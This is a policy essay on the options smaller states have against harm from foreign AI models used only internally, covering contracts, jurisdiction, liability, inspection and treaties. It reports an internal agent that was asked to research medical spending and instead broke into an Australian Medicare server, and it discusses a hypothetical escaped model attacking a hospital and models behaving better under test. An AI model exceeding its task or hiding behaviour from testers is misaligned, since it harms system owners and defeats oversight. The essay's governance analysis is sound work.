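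Leicht's *Cut Off* (May 2026) sets out a trade of computing power for access. The host offers a site and cheap energy, and the American companies guarantee access to frontier models in return. If the companies break the agreement, the host can cut the power to their expensive data centre. This gives them a financial reason to lobby against any attempt by Washington to restrict access. The same threat could enforce a safety condition, but under Leicht's version developers would have to sell more of their product, which they usually want to do anyway.

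Chatham House recommends that countries offer specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that allies pool their positions in the supply chain to obtain access before they consider building a frontier model together.

Leicht doesn't reject pressure through the supply chain altogether. In the June interview he discussed a possible allied project to build a frontier model, which he guessed would need about three million advanced Nvidia chips. He said the allies could bargain for the chips with their lithography machines and memory, and might have to threaten to limit supplies. This can be reconciled with his January position. The allies would be offering continued supplies in exchange for chips, a deal the United States might prefer to a fight, while a demand to halt AI development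 would offer it much less. But modest safety conditions are closer to the chip deal than to a halt, so his January argument is weaker against them.

The main reply to Leicht is that access doesn't make an accident inside a foreign company less likely. Suppose a contract guarantees France every model sold in the United States, on the same day and terms. In June, M isn't on sale anywhere, so France has no access to it and the developer hasn't broken the contract. Leicht said that the withdrawal of Fable 5 complied with equal access, because American customers couldn't use it either. If M escaped in July and attacked a hospital in Lyon, the contract would have done nothing to prevent it.

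Access could still reduce the damage, because French hospitals could use good models to find and fix security flaws before an escaped model exploited them, and to recover afterwards. But the models they could buy in July might be weaker than M.

When his interviewer asked about loss of control, Leicht said that giving more countries a stake in AI should lead to fewer reckless decisions, partly because they could withdraw computing power or supply-chain inputs. He also expects better decisions in a stable world than in one where most countries feel desperate, but admits he can't trace each step from a data centre in Japan to a safer AI system. Withdrawing inputs relies on the same power as a conditional export licence, and a country that never intended to use that power for safety would do little to discourage reckless decisions this way.

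Leicht's political argument is stronger. Stanford FSI reports that rogue AI agents and other large cross-border risks have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty, which focus on dependence and access. A finance minister would find it easier to defend a data centre deal that brings investment and better tools than a decision to risk the chip industry over an accident that may never happen.

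A government could ask for both in the same contract. A host state might offer a gigawatt of capacity in return for equal access, prompt reports of escaped models and a confidential notice whenever the developer starts using a more capable model internally. The notice would cost little money but would reveal something about the developer's progress. For M, the host would learn on 1 June that staff had a new model, 167 days before the European release.

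## Legal claims after harm and agreements between states

A notice clause in a data-centre contract depends on the developer wanting something from the host government. A government without such a contract can still apply its own law to harm on its territory, wherever the model was running, and can negotiate rules on internal use with other governments. It can do both even if the developer sells nothing in the country.

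### Jurisdiction over harm felt at home

Under the effects principle, a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that causes harm within its borders. In the classic case, a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France objected, but the international court of the time found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law, partly because the effects occurred on a Turkish ship. The principle is now routine in competition law. In a 2017 judgment on the chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

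Suppose M escapes in July and shuts down a hospital in Lyon. The effects would be immediate and substantial, so the dispute would be about whether the developer could have foreseen them. After the incidents of 2026, the developer would struggle to deny that an agent might break into outside systems. France could therefore apply its law to M even though nobody in Europe had bought or used it. The AI Act probably doesn't cover such a model.

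Applying French law to M is much easier than enforcing it. French police would need American help to collect evidence in San Francisco. Extradition generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and an American court would have to approve it.

The effects principle also works best after the harm has happened. Competition authorities sometimes review mergers between foreign companies in advance, but those companies usually have sales in the authority's territory. A state would struggle to show an immediate effect if it claimed authority over every foreign laboratory that might one day harm it.

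### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs a case Australia faced in 2026, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
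| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public and orders a review |
| October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations |

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

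The flaw remained on a live government website for 88 days after the agent found it, and OpenAI knew about it for the last 34 of those days. The government called the impact minor. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia noticed the notification email a day and a half after it arrived.

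The government had several legal options. ITPro reports that its taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to refer the matter to the police. Australia's computer-crime offences can apply to conduct abroad if a result occurs in Australia, so a server's location in California would not have prevented a prosecution. Intent would have been harder to establish, because the basic offence of unauthorised access requires that a person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI had asked for statistics, and its staff apparently didn't learn of the break-in until August.

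A prosecutor could have argued that OpenAI's corporate culture tolerated such conduct, which Australian law sometimes treats as evidence of a company's intent. That would have been difficult to argue because the company found the incident through its own review. The government could also have sued for the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, and would have needed to show carelessness rather than intent. But the claim would have been small, over an old system that the agency already planned to retire.

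None of these options had led to a penalty by the end of November. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This reason is odd, since the victim was a government agency that could have reported it. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, says OpenAI probably committed no offence under current law. The government hasn't published a finding on this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

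OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force on 29 September, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). At the October hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. So the best-documented case of an unreleased foreign model harming a non-leading state became known only because the developer chose to disclose it. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that such disclosure was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

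The government's main remedy is its planned market-access law, which is due in parliament in 2027, according to The Standard. The criminal law proposals don't obviously require a model to be sold, but they are much less certain to become law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes the recommendations, shows that the review only asked departments to consider options. One option is an offence that would apply when a model does something harmful and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

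### Whether liability deters accidents

Under a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors would not need to prove what anyone at the company intended. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty if an associate pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. For AI, prosecutors would ask whether the developer had isolated its test environment and monitored its agents.

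A law that depends on intent or knowledge gives a company little legal reason to look for incidents, because finding one can only make its legal position worse. A penalty for any harmful incident can also discourage reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays €10 million if it reports a breach and €50 million if the authorities discover one that it concealed. If they discover one concealed breach in ten, concealment costs €5 million on average, half as much as reporting. At that detection rate, reporting would be cheaper only if the penalty for concealment exceeded €100 million or the penalty after a prompt report fell below €5 million.

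The Australian review seems to have recognized this problem. Bot Mutiny quotes its recommendation to explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. These protections would have suited the Medicare case, in which detection depended almost entirely on OpenAI. They also make the law less effective as punishment, so a government has to decide whether learning about incidents matters more to it than fining developers.

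Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines work. Bot Mutiny reports that he told the Guardian the companies are so wealthy "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and that he wants their leaders to be criminally liable. Personal liability would get executives' attention, but it is hard to impose on people who never visit Australia. Some of a company's response to an accident is also unrelated to courts. In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents, Information Age reports. A month of searching at that rate costs over $15 million, probably far more than Australia could have claimed for an old statistics portal.

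Civil claims by victims have one advantage over fines, because many US state courts will enforce a foreign order to compensate a victim but not a foreign fine. This matters when a company has no offices, income or other assets in Australia that a court there could seize, since the winner must then take the judgment to the United States. A hospital in Lyon could also sue directly in California, though it would need to prove what M had done and why, mostly from the developer's own files.

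The EU's new product liability law is less helpful. It covers software and applies from December 2026, but a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A developer whose unreleased model escaped from California could try this defence, so the victim would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

### Harm too large to pay for

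Liability becomes a weaker incentive to prevent harm as the possible harm grows beyond what the company owns. Suppose better containment would cost M's developer €30 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The catastrophe would cost €500 billion, so the measure would prevent €250 million of expected harm a year and is worthwhile. But victims would have an even chance of winning in court and could recover at most €100 billion from the company. Better containment would therefore save the developer only €25 million a year in expected damages (0.05% × 50% × €100 billion), less than it costs.

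Strict liability would help because victims would not have to prove carelessness. If it raised their chance of winning to 80%, containment would save the developer €40 million, so the developer would pay for it. But even if victims were certain to win, the developer would save only €50 million, so the threat of damages would not persuade it to buy a €100 million measure that was worth its price to the world as a whole. The threat would be weaker still if a catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed the people who might sue.

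The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages in smaller accidents to charge the developer for the much larger harm it had risked. If one accident in a thousand of a certain kind led to the €500 billion catastrophe, €400 billion of that harm would go unpaid, so each small accident would carry an extra €400 million in damages. Such a rule might have led to large damages for the Medicare breach.

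The figure of one in a thousand is invented, and a court would have to estimate the real one. Assessors with far more access than a judge can't yet estimate such rare risks well. Many European legal systems also resist punitive damages, and an American court might treat a large foreign award as a fine and refuse to enforce it. The proposal would work best in American courts, so it would again rely on the home country.

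A state could instead require developers to buy insurance, so that they pay for some of the risk before an accident. But insurers have limits too, and a foreign state would have to enforce the requirement on a company that may sell nothing there.

### The home government's duty to prevent harm

International law also places a duty on the state where the harm starts. In the 1930s, fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. A tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious harm of this kind in another, and ordered compensation and controls on the smelter. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about them.

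Lawyers describe this as a duty of due diligence. The United States could be responsible for an escape from an American laboratory if it knew of a serious danger and took no reasonable steps. It is now easier to show that officials knew, because California is due to receive regular summaries of risk from internal use, and a government that suffers an incident can put Washington on notice with a formal letter. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission wrote draft articles on hazardous activities that fit M surprisingly well. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. Under them, the home state should assess the risk, authorise the activity and notify countries that may be affected.

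The drafts are not a treaty, however, and they concern harm through "physical consequences", which might include a hospital fire but probably not a stolen database. Governments disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is binding or only good practice.

A larger difficulty is finding a court. Canada had agreed to the smelter arbitration, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s and China doesn't accept it either, so Australia could not normally sue either of them there over an AI accident. The UN General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion without either country's consent. After a campaign led by Vanuatu, the court issued one on climate change in 2025. It said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm, including harm by private companies. A similar opinion on AI would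 take years and wouldn't bind anyone, but smaller states could use it in American courts and in negotiations.

Other countries could also seek a treaty that makes a developer's home government pay for harm. Under the 1972 space liability convention, a launching state is liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar treaty for AI would give governments a strong reason to supervise their developers, but it would bind only those that agreed to it.

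### What inspectors would have to check

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty with binding commitments, but it has the same gap as product law. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agreement aimed at internal use would need different commitments and ways for the parties to verify them.

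| Promise | What inspectors check | Possible methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs | Computation used in each run | Records from chips, repeating parts of the training | Chips at a secret site |
| Limit or report internal use | Computing time spent on the developer's own work | Network monitors, audits of chip time | Staff requests can look like customer requests |
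| Test models before staff use them | Results for the version actually in use | Supervised tests, digital fingerprints of the weights | A model may behave better in tests |

Training runs are the easiest to check. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a three-step method. Chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. The developer keeps enough information about each run to show how training produced those weights. Inspectors read the records from a sample of chips and check that each record matches a declared run, partly by repeating short sections of the training. Governments also track chip sales so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

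Sampling lets inspectors look for undeclared runs by checking only a small share of the chips. Suppose M's developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5% of them for an undeclared run. If every chip keeps a reliable record, inspectors who pick 60 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one from that run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the run uses only 1% of the chips, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Sampling won't reveal the run if it uses chips that the inspectors don't know about, or if the developer can forge the records.

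Internal use is harder to measure. Inspectors could subtract declared training and customer use from a site's total computing time, which would leave internal work or idle time. But the developer could declare its own researchers' use as customer use. Modern training also includes long periods in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results, which can look like ordinary use to a monitor. To enforce a limit on internal research, inspectors would therefore need access to the company's accounts and logs as well as its chips.

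Inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights used in safety tests, then check that staff were using weights with the same fingerprint. Any change to the weights would alter the fingerprint, so this would catch a developer that tested a cautious version of M and gave its engineers a different one. But a developer that updates M every week would produce a new fingerprint each time, and inspectors would have to judge whether each change mattered. The fingerprint also can't show which tools and permissions M has.

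*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) finds that governments could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device separate from the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It also finds that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely more on inspectors and employees than on hardware.

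Rival governments have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They checked large objects leaving the gate, but inspectors checking a company's internal use of AI models would need to look inside, near the weights and research that the company most wants to protect. Supervised tests on a sealed computer could reduce that exposure, but both governments would have to trust the computer.

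### Starting without the leading states

Proposed international agreements differ widely in how much they would restrict developers. The 2025 draft international agreement on superintelligence, cited earlier on chip supply, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, including M's, which uses 300 times that amount. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes oversight above a computing threshold, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under that proposal, M could go ahead if the institutes found its risks acceptable.

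Both would need the United States and China to control most frontier models, but other states could begin some of the work themselves. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a design that could start with fewer states. An international body would certify that a country's government regulates its developers properly. Members would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting AI inputs to them, which would give outsiders a reason to join.

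Trade limits of this kind helped the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. But the United States, a leading producer, supported that treaty from the start. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it, though many others have.

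A coalition that tried to exclude all American AI would hurt its own companies badly, as Australia or the EU would if they did so alone. A more modest group could agree on things that its members can do immediately:

- use one definition and one deadline for incident reports, so that a developer that warns Australia also warns France
- share evidence after an incident and help each other's courts
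- pay for a joint team of inspectors and test its methods on members' own data centres
- ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on the duty to prevent harm

The Australian government has already shown interest in the first of these. The review's *Terms of Reference*, written by the prime minister's department (PM&C), mentions Australia's engagement on common global standards for reporting safety incidents. Common reporting would make the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email to Services Australia much harder to justify, but it would not contain M.

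Members could offer the leading states trained inspectors, neutral test sites and a verification system that already works. They could withhold market access, public contracts or, in a few cases, parts of the chip supply. Their own promises would carry some weight only if members gave something up by making them. A country with no frontier developer gives up nothing by promising to inspect frontier developers, but South Korea, which plans to build a frontier model, would make a real concession by opening that project to foreign inspectors.

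### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

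If M attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could use an incident channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone in Beijing treated it as an act of war. But they would need to know about the attack first, and in the Medicare case even OpenAI took almost two months to notice. Talks and a channel also would not provide for inspections. The two countries have reached narrow agreements before, as in 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But that statement had no means of verification, and neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway.

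Inspection of internal use would ask for much more. Each government would worry that the other was cheating and that inspectors would learn its developers' secrets, including military ones. Suppose a government gains G from a secret lead if nobody detects it, and loses L if the other side detects it and the agreement collapses. With a probability of detection d, it does better by complying only if

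dL > (1 − d)G

which means d must be greater than G / (G + L). If the lead is worth three times as much as the agreement, inspectors need a 75% chance of catching a violation. If it is worth 19 times as much, they need 95%, roughly what the sample of 60 chips achieved under ideal conditions. A government that believes superintelligence would give it permanent dominance may put G so high that no realistic inspection is enough. If it fears that a loss of control would destroy its own country too, it has less to gain from a secret lead, and weaker inspections would do.

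The leading states may also prefer an agreement that excludes everyone else. They could warn each other about dangerous models without telling Australia, or accept a level of risk that Australians would reject. Other governments can ask for modest commitments, such as a rule that a warning sent through the channel also goes to any country whose systems are affected. This rule would put little burden on the United States and China and wouldn't expose anyone's research, though neither would have to agree to it.
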